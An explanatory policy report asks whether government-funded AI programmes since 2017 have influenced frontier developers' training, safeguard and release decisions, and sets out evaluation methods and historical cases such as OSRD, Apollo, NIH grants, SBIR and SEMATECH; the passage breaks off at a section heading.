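# Have state-funded public-interest AI programmes changed how frontier AI is developed?

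## What governments have funded since 2017, and what would count as changing frontier AI

Since 2017 most large economies have adopted a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and spent public money on university chairs, supercomputers, language models, safety research, tests of commercial systems and work on technical standards. Governments have usually said the spending would strengthen the national economy and produce AI that serves the public good. Over the same years a small group of companies came to build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, mostly with private capital. Researchers can fairly easily check whether universities filled the chairs and switched on the supercomputers, but it is harder for them to find out whether the spending changed what those companies did.

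### Frontier AI and the decisions behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and work on scientific problems, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. A frontier model from 2023 would count as weak now. Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leading developers in China include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that put the best Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026.

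Universities play little part in this. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%). Companies and universities produced five more together, other bodies produced two, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch AI, a research group, picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for heavy citation, so the list is not a census. It also includes models that are not at the frontier. Industry's share of frontier models is probably higher still, since it accounts for the models built with the most computing power.

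How a frontier model turns out depends largely on four decisions: what to train, at what scale, with what safeguards, and when and how to release it.

Training starts with a large collection of text, code and images. Software running on thousands of specialised chips adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, until the model predicts that material well. Further training on narrower tasks makes it useful as an assistant or a programmer. The choice of material and tasks strongly influences what the model is good at, and a developer can also leave out material, such as texts on making pathogens.

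Scale is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Prabhakar and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, a model it released in December 2024. That is equivalent to a single chip running for about 318 years.

Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and limiting who gets access. A developer can keep a model in-house, sell access to it over the internet while keeping the model on its own computers, or release it as an open-weight model by publishing the parameters so that anyone can download and run it. A company can patch or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall one that others have downloaded. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available through a programming interface, the most common arrangement that year.

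### National strategies since 2017

Canada was first, giving C$125 million over five years in its 2017 federal budget to the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (PCAIS). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) directed the strategy, which included new institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from 2018, lists four goals: more researchers and skilled graduates, strong centres in the three cities, intellectual leadership on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI, and a national research community. The government renewed the strategy in 2021 with C$443.8 million for 2021–31. According to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), the official review by Canada's industry department, the new phase added commercialisation and standards to the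 original work on talent and research.

China followed in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The legal database China Justice Observer summarises the plan's three stages in *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017): keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and a generally world-leading position by 2030. *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard* (Ma, 2017) reported targets for an AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion yuan, then about $148 billion, by 2030. These targets are for the size of the industry, not state spending, so they are not comparable with other countries' budgets.

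European governments announced AI funding in 2018. In March, French president Emmanuel Macron announced €1.5 billion up to 2022, with an emphasis on open data and ethics. The European Commission raised its AI research funding to €1.5 billion for 2018–20, then drew up a coordinated plan with the member states. Germany's federal government promised €3 billion up to 2025 to make the country a leading location for AI and keep the technology responsible. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* offered up to £950 million of support, including money from industry and universities. Of this, £603 million was new and £342 million came from existing budgets. The deal also set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise ministers.

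In February 2019, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing US federal agencies to prioritise AI research, but it provided no new money. Federal research agencies later set up a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing power, data and models.

Asian strategies in these years tended to emphasise using AI. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, India's 2018 strategy put inclusive growth first and named health, farming and education among its priorities. The later IndiaAI Mission pays for computing power, datasets and domestic models, and its portal listed more than 38,000 AI chips by March 2026. Japan linked AI to its ageing population and low productivity. Singapore has committed S$1 billion over five years and wants 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. South Korea's government and industry together plan to install more than 260,000 chips.

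These early plans had little to do with frontier developers. That began to change in 2023, when Britain made what the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls a pivot to "AI safety". Ministers announced an initial £100 million for an expert taskforce. The taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and is now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

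Since then the emphasis has moved again, towards national capacity. Canada set aside C$2 billion for computing in its 2024 budget. The EU's InvestAI initiative has a target of €200 billion in public and private money. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018. The Trump administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. That November it launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

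### Where the public interest meets industry and defence

A public-interest AI programme is state-funded AI work whose stated aim is a public good, such as open research, safety, access or common standards. This definition is broad, because governments almost always cite the public good when they grant subsidies.

The British Sector Deal illustrates the difficulty. Ministers openly presented it as industrial strategy, and it included up to £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance. It also listed £42 million for the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, and £93 million for robots that would spare people dangerous work offshore, underground and in nuclear plants. The AI Now Institute points out that the government described its "grand challenges" in the language of mission-oriented programmes, in which public research funding is organised around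 a stated goal such as a moon landing. But it argues that in practice the challenges corresponded to sectors of the economy and were meant to promote the adoption of AI rather than shape its development.

Canada's programme also combines public-interest work with industrial policy. Of the C$443.8 million for its second phase, ISED lists C$208 million for CIFAR's chairs, research and training, C$40 million for computing and C$8.6 million for standards. Most of the rest, C$185 million, went to helping businesses develop, use and sell AI. A grant to a mining-equipment firm for a smarter drill may be worthwhile, but it is industrial policy. It makes more sense to classify each component of such a strategy separately than to include or exclude the whole strategy.

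Defence also makes public-interest AI funding hard to separate out. Stanford HAI counts $4.6 billion that US federal agencies committed to AI through contracts and similar agreements between 2013 and 2024, 73% of it from the Defense Department. Grants were much larger, at $15.9 billion, and came chiefly from the National Science Foundation and the health department. The same work can also serve both security and public safety. AISI's mandate has centred on serious security risks since February 2025, and a test of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network is useful to both the public and the intelligence services.

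Frontier developers now help to build what governments call national infrastructure. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, for example, has country partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India and elsewhere. These partnerships may give a government influence over the company, or the company influence over the government.

### Public and private money

Canada budgeted C$125 million for PCAIS for 2017–22 and C$443.8 million for 2021–31. OpenAI reportedly took in US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web). At about 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the ten-year Canadian budget equals roughly three days of OpenAI's revenue that quarter. Anthropic reported US$16.96 billion for the same quarter, though it counts sales through its cloud partners more fully than OpenAI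 does.

Revenue is a loose guide to what a company can put into its models, and costs are a slightly better one. Dina puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, which together with the revenue implies operating costs of about $21 billion. Stanford HAI estimates that the US federal government spent about $20.4 billion in total on AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024, and the median grant was $304,000.

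The same report compares those twelve years of public money with $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025. Comparing twelve years with one overstates the relative size of public funding. Federal agencies committed about $5.9 billion in 2024, the latest year on record, which is around a fiftieth of private investment in 2025.

Stanford HAI finds about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in Europe from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. These totals exclude grants, for which no systematic data exist, so they miss much of the funding promised in the French and German strategies. They also count some long-term contracts at their maximum value, which may exceed actual spending. Correcting both problems would still leave public funding far below private funding.

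A gap this large means governments cannot steer frontier AI by outspending the companies that develop it. It is weaker evidence against cheaper approaches, such as funding tests or training researchers, which cost very little compared with a data centre and produce things developers may still want.

### How public money could reach a developer

State-funded programmes could plausibly change frontier AI development in seven ways. Public computing power, such as NAIRR or Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), could let outside researchers produce findings that developers use or have to answer. A publicly funded model could become a rival to companies' models, or an open example that companies copy. Chairs and scholarships could help train people who later make decisions inside the companies. Publicly funded safety research could produce methods that developers build into their models. Government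 testers could find a dangerous weakness in time for the developer to fix it before release. Work on standards could turn one laboratory's good practice into something that customers, insurers or legislators expect of every laboratory. Finally, a government could make its grants, computing power or purchases conditional on a company changing its conduct.

The question for each of these programmes is whether it has leverage, meaning the power to change the decisions frontier developers make about training, safeguards or release. If a state tester shows a company that its new model will help plan a cyberattack, and the company strengthens its filters before launch, that counts, provided the company would not have found and fixed the fault anyway. It would also count if a developer adopted a training method from a publicly funded laboratory, even if no official had planned it. A university that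 trains its own model on a public supercomputer has done something useful, perhaps exactly what the programme promised, but this does not count unless it leads a frontier developer to act differently. A graduate who takes a job at OpenAI does not count either, unless the company's work changes as a result. Public money that mainly supplies companies with better staff may just speed them up, which could work against a programme's stated aim.

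Official evaluations seldom examine whether a programme changed frontier AI development. ISED's evaluators asked eleven questions about the Canadian strategy, on topics such as collaboration, training, investment, economic benefit and the country's international standing, but none about the conduct of frontier developers. It is reasonable for evaluators to check a programme against its own objectives, but a good result is therefore little evidence of influence over those developers.

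Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. A public programme could therefore change how a company trains its models without outsiders being able to tell. Changes to testing and release are easier to see, because companies publish safety reports and launch their products publicly, so the available evidence will tend to show more influence from programmes that act late in a model's development.

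## How evaluators separate a programme's effect from what would have happened anyway

When a frontier developer visibly changes its conduct, outsiders still have to work out whether a public programme caused the change. Evaluators of research funding have dealt with this problem for decades. Most of their methods look for a credible way to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

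### From inputs to impact

Evaluators usually start by writing down how they expect a programme to work, called a theory of change. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes this as a chain from inputs (the resources committed) to outputs (what the programme delivers), outcomes (early or medium-term results) and impacts (long-term results). For a public supercomputer, the inputs are money and staff, and the outputs are the GPU-hours researchers receive. One outcome might be a new method for catching a model that deceives its users. The impact would come later, if developers adopted the method and their models became more honest. Every step depends on assumptions, for example that safety researchers will apply for time on the machine and that developers will read what they publish.

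The guidance deals with AI that the state uses, such as a chatbot on a government website or a tool that helps officials check grant applications. Officials can often choose at random who gets access to such software, so the government advises evaluators to consider a randomised experiment first. Evaluators can't choose at random which frontier developers will be more careful, but other parts of the advice carry over. Evaluators should record a baseline, meaning the situation before the programme begins, and repeat their work as the technology changes.

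Where national AI strategies are monitored at all, most monitoring covers only the early steps between a programme and its effects. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) compared the strategies of twelve countries and found that five used indicators systematically: Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea. Argentina's plan had more than 70 indicators but did not give their data sources. The indicators the paper classes as most relevant include counts of AI papers, patents, researchers, postgraduates and companies using AI. None of them measures what a frontier developer trains, tests or releases.

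Rosemberg, Obando and El-Rayyes (2024), in *What methods work for evaluating the impact of public investments in RD&I*, collected 107 evaluations of publicly funded research and innovation for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most measured outcomes but not final impact. The paper attributes this to timing, complexity and a lack of data. The benefits of research can take decades to appear, but evaluators hired by governments may have about a year to report. Counting grants and surveying recipients is much quicker. A survey can show that researchers valued their time on a supercomputer, but those researchers may not know whether OpenAI read their results. They also have an obvious reason to speak well of the programme.

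One DSIT-commissioned evaluation comes closer to examining developers' conduct. It covers AISI's first two years, with findings due by early 2026. In its evaluation strategy, DSIT (2025) says AISI works with developers and others to influence how AI is developed. But the examples of impact it gives for the evaluation are advanced research, support for a new scientific field and international agreement on how to respond to safety problems. An evaluator could report good results on all of these without finding that any company had changed a decision.

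### The counterfactual

Let Y(1) be the outcome for an organisation with the programme, and Y(0) the outcome for the same organisation at the same time without it. Then:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

For an organisation that took part in a programme, the counterfactual, Y(0), is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators have to estimate it, as the consultancy Frontier Economics explains in its *Rapid evidence review of counterfactual methodologies to evaluate research & innovation programmes* (2024), written for Britain's main public research funder. A programme can have no effect even when the results look good. If a company publishes a new safety test in June with state support, and would have done so without it, the support had no effect. If the company would otherwise have waited until December, the effect is publication six months earlier, which may be valuable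 but is a much smaller effect than producing the test.

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the programme. Cunningham, Gök and Laredo (2012), in *The Impact of Direct Support to R&D and Innovation in Firms*, sort the evidence on company grants by whether it concerns inputs, outputs or behaviour. Input additionality is the extra resources that a firm commits because of public support. Suppose a government gives £10 million for safety research to a developer that would have spent £40 million of its own money on it anyway. If the developer's total spending on this research rises to £50 million, the whole grant is additional. If it rises only to £44 million, input additionality is £4 million, and the developer has in effect moved £6 million of its own money to something else.

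Output additionality is the extra results that funding produces, such as safety tools that would not otherwise exist. Behavioural additionality is a lasting change in how the organisation works, such as a developer continuing to run a state-funded safety test on every new model after the grant ends. In *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour*, the OECD urged governments to ask how their money influences the conduct and direction of company research, as well as how much extra spending and output it brings.

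Behavioural additionality overlaps with leverage, but a government can have leverage without it. If a company postpones one launch because of a government test, the government had leverage over that decision. There is behavioural additionality only if the company also handles later launches differently.

Public support can produce one form of additionality without the others. *R&D and innovation policy in the Western Balkans* studied small and medium-sized firms in six countries and found that public support changed their behaviour, but found no extra inputs or outputs. A government that measured only spending and products would have concluded that the support had no effect.

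Evidence on how programmes change firms' behaviour is the scarcest. Cunningham and colleagues found 43 pieces of evidence on input additionality, 25 on output additionality and nine on behavioural additionality. Only two of the studies they reviewed examined whether effects lasted. Participants in a 2016 European Commission exercise concluded that evaluators favoured statistical measures of inputs and outputs and needed to better understand how grants changed firms.

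Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Gök, in *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, traces the term "behavioural additionality" to 1995 and finds at least four meanings in the literature, from an extension of input additionality to a change in a firm's general conduct. As a remedy, Gök proposes studying organisational routines, a firm's established ways of doing things. At a frontier developer, the list of tests a model must pass before launch would be one such routine. An evaluator can ask who added a test and when.

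### A compute grant in numbers

In an invented programme, 200 university groups apply for time on a public supercomputer and 100 get it. The table gives the average number of papers per group.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Losers | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Funding panels are supposed to pick strong groups, so the winners may already publish more than other groups before they receive a grant. For example, if groups with public computing power publish five more papers than groups without it, but were already three papers ahead before the grant, the five-paper gap does not reflect the grant's effect alone. DSIT gives this selection as one reason why counterfactuals for science funding are so hard to establish.

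Comparing the winners with their own past gives an increase of three papers. This is probably too high as well, since the losers also published more in the second year, perhaps because better software had helped everyone. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting the losers' change from the winners' change. With W for the winners' average, L for the losers' average, 1 for the year before and 2 for the year after, the formula is:

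effect = (W₂ − W₁) − (L₂ − L₁) = (9 − 6) − (4 − 3) = 2

On this estimate, the winners would have published seven papers each without the grant, and the grant added two. The minister's figure of five also includes the three-paper lead that the winners had from the start. Selection therefore made the minister's figure two and a half times the grant's estimated effect.

The method assumes that without the grant, the winners' output would have risen by the same number of papers as the losers' did, which evaluators call parallel trends. But the winners' output might instead have grown by the same proportion. The losers' output grew by a third, from three papers to four. At that rate, the winners would have reached eight papers without the grant, so the grant would have added only one. The table doesn't show which assumption is right, so evaluators check whether the two groups' output moved together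 over several earlier years. They also often match winners with losers that had a similar chance of winning, judging by size, field and record.

Matching accounts only for recorded characteristics. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Kauko's argument that firms already planning to do more research are more likely to win subsidies, and would do more research even without one. The same is true of a university group that has just hired two brilliant students. Difference-in-differences was still the most common approach in Frontier Economics' review, since it needs only before-and-after figures for funded and unfunded groups and doesn't require funding to be assigned by lottery.

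### Applicants near the cut-off

Regression discontinuity suits programmes that rank their applicants. Suppose a panel scored each group out of 100 and gave computing time to those scoring 75 or more, the threshold in an Italian research grant that Frontier Economics describes. A group with 76 is probably much like a group with 74, and small chance differences in marking may have decided which one got the time.

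The evaluator first picks a band of scores around the cut-off of 75, say from 70 to 80, and checks that groups on either side of the cut-off looked alike before the grant. The evaluator then plots later publications against scores, fits one line below the cut-off and another above it, and measures the gap between the lines at 75. If the lower line reaches 5.5 papers there and the upper line starts at 7, the estimated effect is 1.5 papers. A careful evaluator repeats the exercise with wider and narrower bands, and also tries a false cut-off, such as 65, where no jump should appear.

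Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off gives stronger evidence than difference-in-differences, provided that the panel funded applicants strictly by score and the cut-off determined nothing else. If officials steered the groups that just missed out towards another fund, the difference in outcomes would reflect the effects of both programmes. The method also needs many applicants with scores close to the cut-off.

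A bigger drawback is that the estimate applies only to groups near the cut-off. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a support programme's average success tends to depend on a few very successful cases among many weaker ones. If one group out of 100 invents a training method that frontier developers adopt, it may well have scored 95, in which case the comparison at 75 would not include it.

### Too few companies to compare

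HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's evaluation manual, lists conditions that make comparison groups less feasible, including a programme that changes as it runs, a distant link between programme and outcome, a small sample and the lack of an equivalent group to compare with. Attempts to influence frontier AI tend to meet all four.

There are too few frontier developers for most statistical methods to work. Suppose six of them let a government draw lots and offer a safety programme to three. There are 20 ways to pick three from six, so even if all three chosen companies improved more than all three others, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 20. That is the clearest result the experiment could give, and a single company that broke the pattern would weaken it. By contrast, the only randomised trial of a research or innovation programme in Frontier Economics'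 review, a British lottery for innovation vouchers, had survey answers from more than 1,400 small firms.

Frontier Economics suggests synthetic control as another method for programmes that reach only one or a few organisations. The evaluator combines several organisations outside the programme into a composite whose past matches that of the one in the programme, then checks whether the two diverge. A composite of Google and Anthropic would be hard to defend as a comparison for OpenAI, because the same government body may test models from all three, and developers can read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. A programme that changed one company could soon change the others, and the comparison would then show no effect.

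Developers are secretive about training, so even basic facts are hard to get, and evaluators also need to treat what companies volunteer with care. A developer may thank a government tester for finding a fault because it wants to stay on good terms with ministers, or insist that it would have found the fault anyway to protect its reputation for competence.

DSIT warns that the benefits of science programmes can take years or decades to appear, and by then the models that a programme set out to influence are long out of date. Evaluators who report early will therefore find few effects, while those who wait will be comparing models that differ too much for the baseline to be of much use.

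Laws, markets and other policies also change while a programme runs. If a developer rewrote its testing rules in the spring of 2025, the cause could have been the end of the US executive order on AI safety, AISI's shift towards security, a rival's new model or a demand from a large customer. Difference-in-differences would normally remove influences that affect all developers, but it needs developers outside the programme for comparison.

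### Tracing one decision

When evaluators cannot construct a comparison group, HM Treasury suggests methods that examine the causal chain. In contribution analysis, the evaluator gathers evidence for each link in the theory of change, considers what else could have produced the result, and revises the account. This can support a reasoned case that the programme contributed, but it does not give a precise figure for how much. Process tracing uses similar reasoning to test whether one proposed mechanism explains a single event.

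Suppose government testers warn a developer on 3 March that its unreleased model can help people break into computer networks, and the company launches the model on 20 March with stricter filters. An investigator would first list other possible reasons for the stricter filters: the company's own staff had found the fault, a scandal at a competitor had frightened the managers, or a large customer had asked for them.

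Each explanation should leave different evidence. If the testers' warning prompted the work, the company's records should show it starting after 3 March. Records of engineers building the same filters on 24 February would disprove the claim, at least in its simple form. A public statement thanking the testers is weak evidence, because the company might issue one either way. An internal message showing that a manager wanted to launch without the filters until the warning arrived would be much stronger.

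Investigators can put numbers on this with Bayesian updating, which HM Treasury lists as an addition to such methods. Suppose the investigator starts with a 25% belief that the testers were decisive, which is odds of 1 to 3. The investigator also judges that such a message would turn up 60% of the time if they were decisive and 10% of the time if they were not. Finding it multiplies the odds by six:

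new odds = old odds × (0.60 ÷ 0.10) = 1/3 × 6 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 67%. All the starting figures are judgements, and another investigator could choose different ones. Writing them down before the search makes it harder to treat every discovery as support for the favourite theory.

Gök describes the counterfactual as a tree of decisions, in which the evaluator goes back to every point where events could have gone differently. Without the warning on 3 March, a final internal check might have caught the fault before launch. Alternatively, the company might have released the model with weak filters, a user might have exposed the problem two days later, and the company might have fixed it within a week. In the second case, the testers spared the public about nine days of risk, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than an evaluator would infer from the warning and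 the repair alone.

Outsiders can seldom read a developer's internal messages, so they usually rely on dates, accounts from the company and the government, and whether the company's change matches the government's advice too closely to be a coincidence. HM Treasury cautions that evidence for one mechanism may not rule out another. For example, government testers and the company's staff could have found the same fault independently.

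### Four questions to ask of each programme

A public programme can fail to influence frontier AI at several points, so it makes sense to check them in order.

1. Was the thing delivered? Budgets, installed chips, filled chairs and published tests can answer this, and official evaluations are at their most reliable here.

2. Did frontier developers use it or respond to it? A developer might cite a paper, run a publicly funded test, give government testers access to a model or answer their findings. A general statement of support for the programme is not enough.

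3. Did a decision of theirs change? The change has to concern training, safeguards or release. A developer can run a government's test, publish the score and launch exactly as planned.

4. Would it have changed anyway? The answer will nearly always be a judgement of probability. Signs that the company had already planned the change, or that competitors outside the programme made it at the same time, count against the programme. Signs that the company had resisted the change until the programme intervened count in its favour.

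## What earlier state research missions did to industry

Economists have asked similar questions about older state research programmes, often with much better data than anyone has on frontier AI. Drug companies, energy start-ups and chipmakers file patents and report their spending, and there are enough of them to form a comparison group. Economists have mostly studied whether public money led firms to invent more or grow faster. Fewer have studied whether it changed what firms chose to work on, which is closer to the question in this report.

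### Wartime contracts and the race to the moon

During the Second World War the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities more than half a billion dollars, under more than 2,000 contracts, to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent problems. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat grouped American patents by county and technology. They compared groups in which OSRD had funded many inventions, such as electronics in a county with a large radar laboratory, with groups in which it had funded few. The heavily funded groups pulled ahead in patenting after the war and kept their lead until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields OSRD had funded.

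That shift is the clearest case in this literature of a state programme changing an industry's direction. It is hard to say how much of it came from the wartime contracts alone, since the Cold War soon brought military money to many of the same laboratories. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that politicians who want to repeat the success tend to invoke the Manhattan Project instead of OSRD. The Manhattan Project built one weapon in secret, whereas OSRD spread its work across hundreds of organisations, which kept the staff and the know-how when the war ended.

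During the moon race in the mid-1960s, NASA received over 0.7% of American GDP, and at the peak its contractors employed about ten times as many people as the agency. NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at the work, so it is hard to tell how much the contracts changed those firms.

In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what getting into space required, without relying on NASA's own choices. They searched for the same technologies in American patents from before 1958 to identify which industries in which counties already had relevant expertise. They then compared those industries with others from 1947 to 1992. Those industries grew by 35% to 50% in employment, capital and output relative to the rest. Kantor and Whalley found no sign of benefits to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties.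 The contractors grew but had not become more productive even by the early 1990s.

They also estimated that each dollar spent on the space programme added about 30 cents to local output, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending. The estimate deserves some caution, because it was 1.6 in Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot*. But even then they judged the space race to be about as good for growth as ordinary government spending, so neither version supports the idea that it was an unusually good investment. They also warned in the draft that the method leaves out NASA's own research centres, its university grants, other countries and everything except manufacturing, so satellite services and most software would not appear in the results.

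### Mazzucato's case for missions

The best-known advocate of such programmes is Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. In *Mission Economy* (2021) she argues that governments should set ambitious public goals, take early risks that companies avoid, and shape new markets instead of just repairing old ones. Her main example is Apollo. NASA coordinated a huge number of organisations well, and people worked harder because everyone understood the goal.

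Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026), in *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, support part of this with national data, estimating that public research spending had strong and persistent positive effects on the American economy between 1947 and 2018. National figures can include benefits that spread across the country, which a comparison of counties will miss. But there is only one American economy, so the estimate depends on separating the effects of research spending from those of everything else that changed at the same time. Faster growth would also not show that the missions steered private companies.

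Critics have doubted the commercial value of missions since the 1960s. The economic historian Robert Fogel questioned it in 1966, during the space race, and in surveys a few years later space scientists mostly described NASA's contribution to technology as incremental. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor attributes the lack of spillovers to the kind of work NASA bought, in which engineers combined existing ideas and developed them faster but added little new knowledge. In the same interview, Whalley advises judging a mission by how much one values completing it.

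That rule makes sense for AI too. If a government says its programme will make frontier models safer, neither economic growth nor the size of the companies it funds shows whether the programme succeeded. NASA had complete control over what its contractors built for it, but the rest of American manufacturing changed little.

### Medical grants and company patents

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, mostly pays universities and hospitals. It therefore has to influence drug companies through published science, as a public AI laboratory would have to influence OpenAI.

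In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) measured how NIH funding affects patenting by companies. Each institute within the NIH ranks its applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. By luck, some areas of research have more applications just above the cut-off than expected, and others have fewer. The researchers took the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and treated the unexpected funding as random. They then looked at later patents by drug and biotechnology companies, across some 14,000 combinations of disease, scientific field and year.

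An extra $10 million in NIH funding for an area produced about 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that used all the variation in funding, with controls for disease, field and year, gave 3.2 with a much narrower range. Azoulay and colleagues also counted all company patents in the area, whether or not they cited NIH-funded work. That total rose too, so public research did not simply replace the companies' own.

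Half of the resulting patents were for a different disease from the one the NIH had paid to study. That is good for medicine but discouraging for a government that hopes to steer an industry by choosing research topics, because companies used whatever research was useful to them.

### Small grants to small energy firms

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) pays firms directly. At the Department of Energy, a firm could first win up to $150,000 for nine months of work to prove an idea, and then up to $1 million to develop it. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get money. Each competition had, on average, eleven applicants and fewer than two winners.

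*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) compared firms just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, using applications from more than 4,500 firms between 1995 and 2013. The first grant raised a firm's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250% from an average of 12. It also raised employment by about 19%, revenue by 15% and wages by 11%. The size of the patent effect is less certain than its existence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite Howell's 2017 paper for an increase of at least 30%, along with a nine-percentage-point rise in the chance of attracting venture capital.

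The larger grant did much less. It doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, about a tenth of the first grant's effect per dollar, and had no detectable effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Even this probably overstates its effect, because there were too few applicants to compare only those near the cut-off, and the winners may have been better firms to begin with.

Howell argues in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the early grants helped young firms that needed the money because they were short of cash and had an unproven idea. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and a disproportionate number of those had found venture capital. Among larger firms that won repeatedly, the grants seem to have replaced private investment. Cohen et al. (2026), reviewing the programme across federal agencies, add that energy has few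 private investors, high technical uncertainty and long development times. Hardly any of these conditions, in the young firms or in the energy sector, apply to frontier AI developers.

The same summary describes a US Air Force experiment that offers evidence against governments specifying exactly what they want. From 2018 the Air Force ran some competitions in which firms could propose anything useful, alongside its usual ones with narrow topics. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to have its technology adopted by the military, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. Part of the gap arose because the open competitions attracted a different kind of firm, but they also had better results among firms that had applied to both.

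### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

Of these cases, SEMATECH is the closest to present-day AI in that the government was dealing with a handful of large, capable companies. In 1987 American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan, and 14 of them formed a joint research organisation with the Defense Department. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million each, and the department contributed up to $100 million a year. The National Academies put the federal total at about $850 million. SEMATECH bought and tested manufacturing equipment rather than designing or selling chips, shared the results with members, and later gave most of its money to equipment makers.

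Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how SEMATECH membership affected companies' own research spending. They theorised that membership could either raise members' total spending, by committing them to research they would otherwise have left to competitors, or lower it, by letting them share work that each had been doing separately.

Irwin and Klenow's data covered 71 American chip firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 members. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%, so members' spending fell by three percentage points relative to non-members'. Some of that fall came from new, research-heavy firms entering the industry, and once Irwin and Klenow controlled for this, it was between one and two points. A fall of 1.4 points means members spent about $300 million a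 year less on research than they would have without SEMATECH, equal to 9% of research spending in the whole sample.

An official checking for input additionality would call that a disaster, since the public put in $100 million a year and private spending fell by three times as much. Irwin and Klenow suggest instead that the 14 firms could learn as much while spending less if they no longer each tested the same machine. In that case SEMATECH worked, but the companies had good reason to set it up without a subsidy.

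Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, disputed the second half of that argument. In theory, firms that jointly commit to shared research may also spend less, so a fall in spending does not show which explanation is right. When they repeated the analysis with more firms and later years, they again found somewhat lower spending, but they had little faith in the underlying models. They put more weight on the fact that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence of behavioural additionality, though the companies might have cooperated even without the government's half of the money.

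It is less clear that SEMATECH rescued the industry. The dollar fell, Washington and Tokyo signed a trade agreement on chips, and the market moved from memory towards microprocessors, where American firms were strong. *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*, a 1992 review by Congress's auditors, found that American firms had stopped losing market share but could not determine how much SEMATECH had contributed.

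The member companies kept control throughout. According to the same auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), members planned and oversaw the research and lent about 60% of the technical staff. Executives told the auditors that lending staff was the easiest way to pass on what SEMATECH learned. When the money shifted towards equipment makers, three members complained that they had not joined for this, and left.

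### Three attempts at intelligent machines

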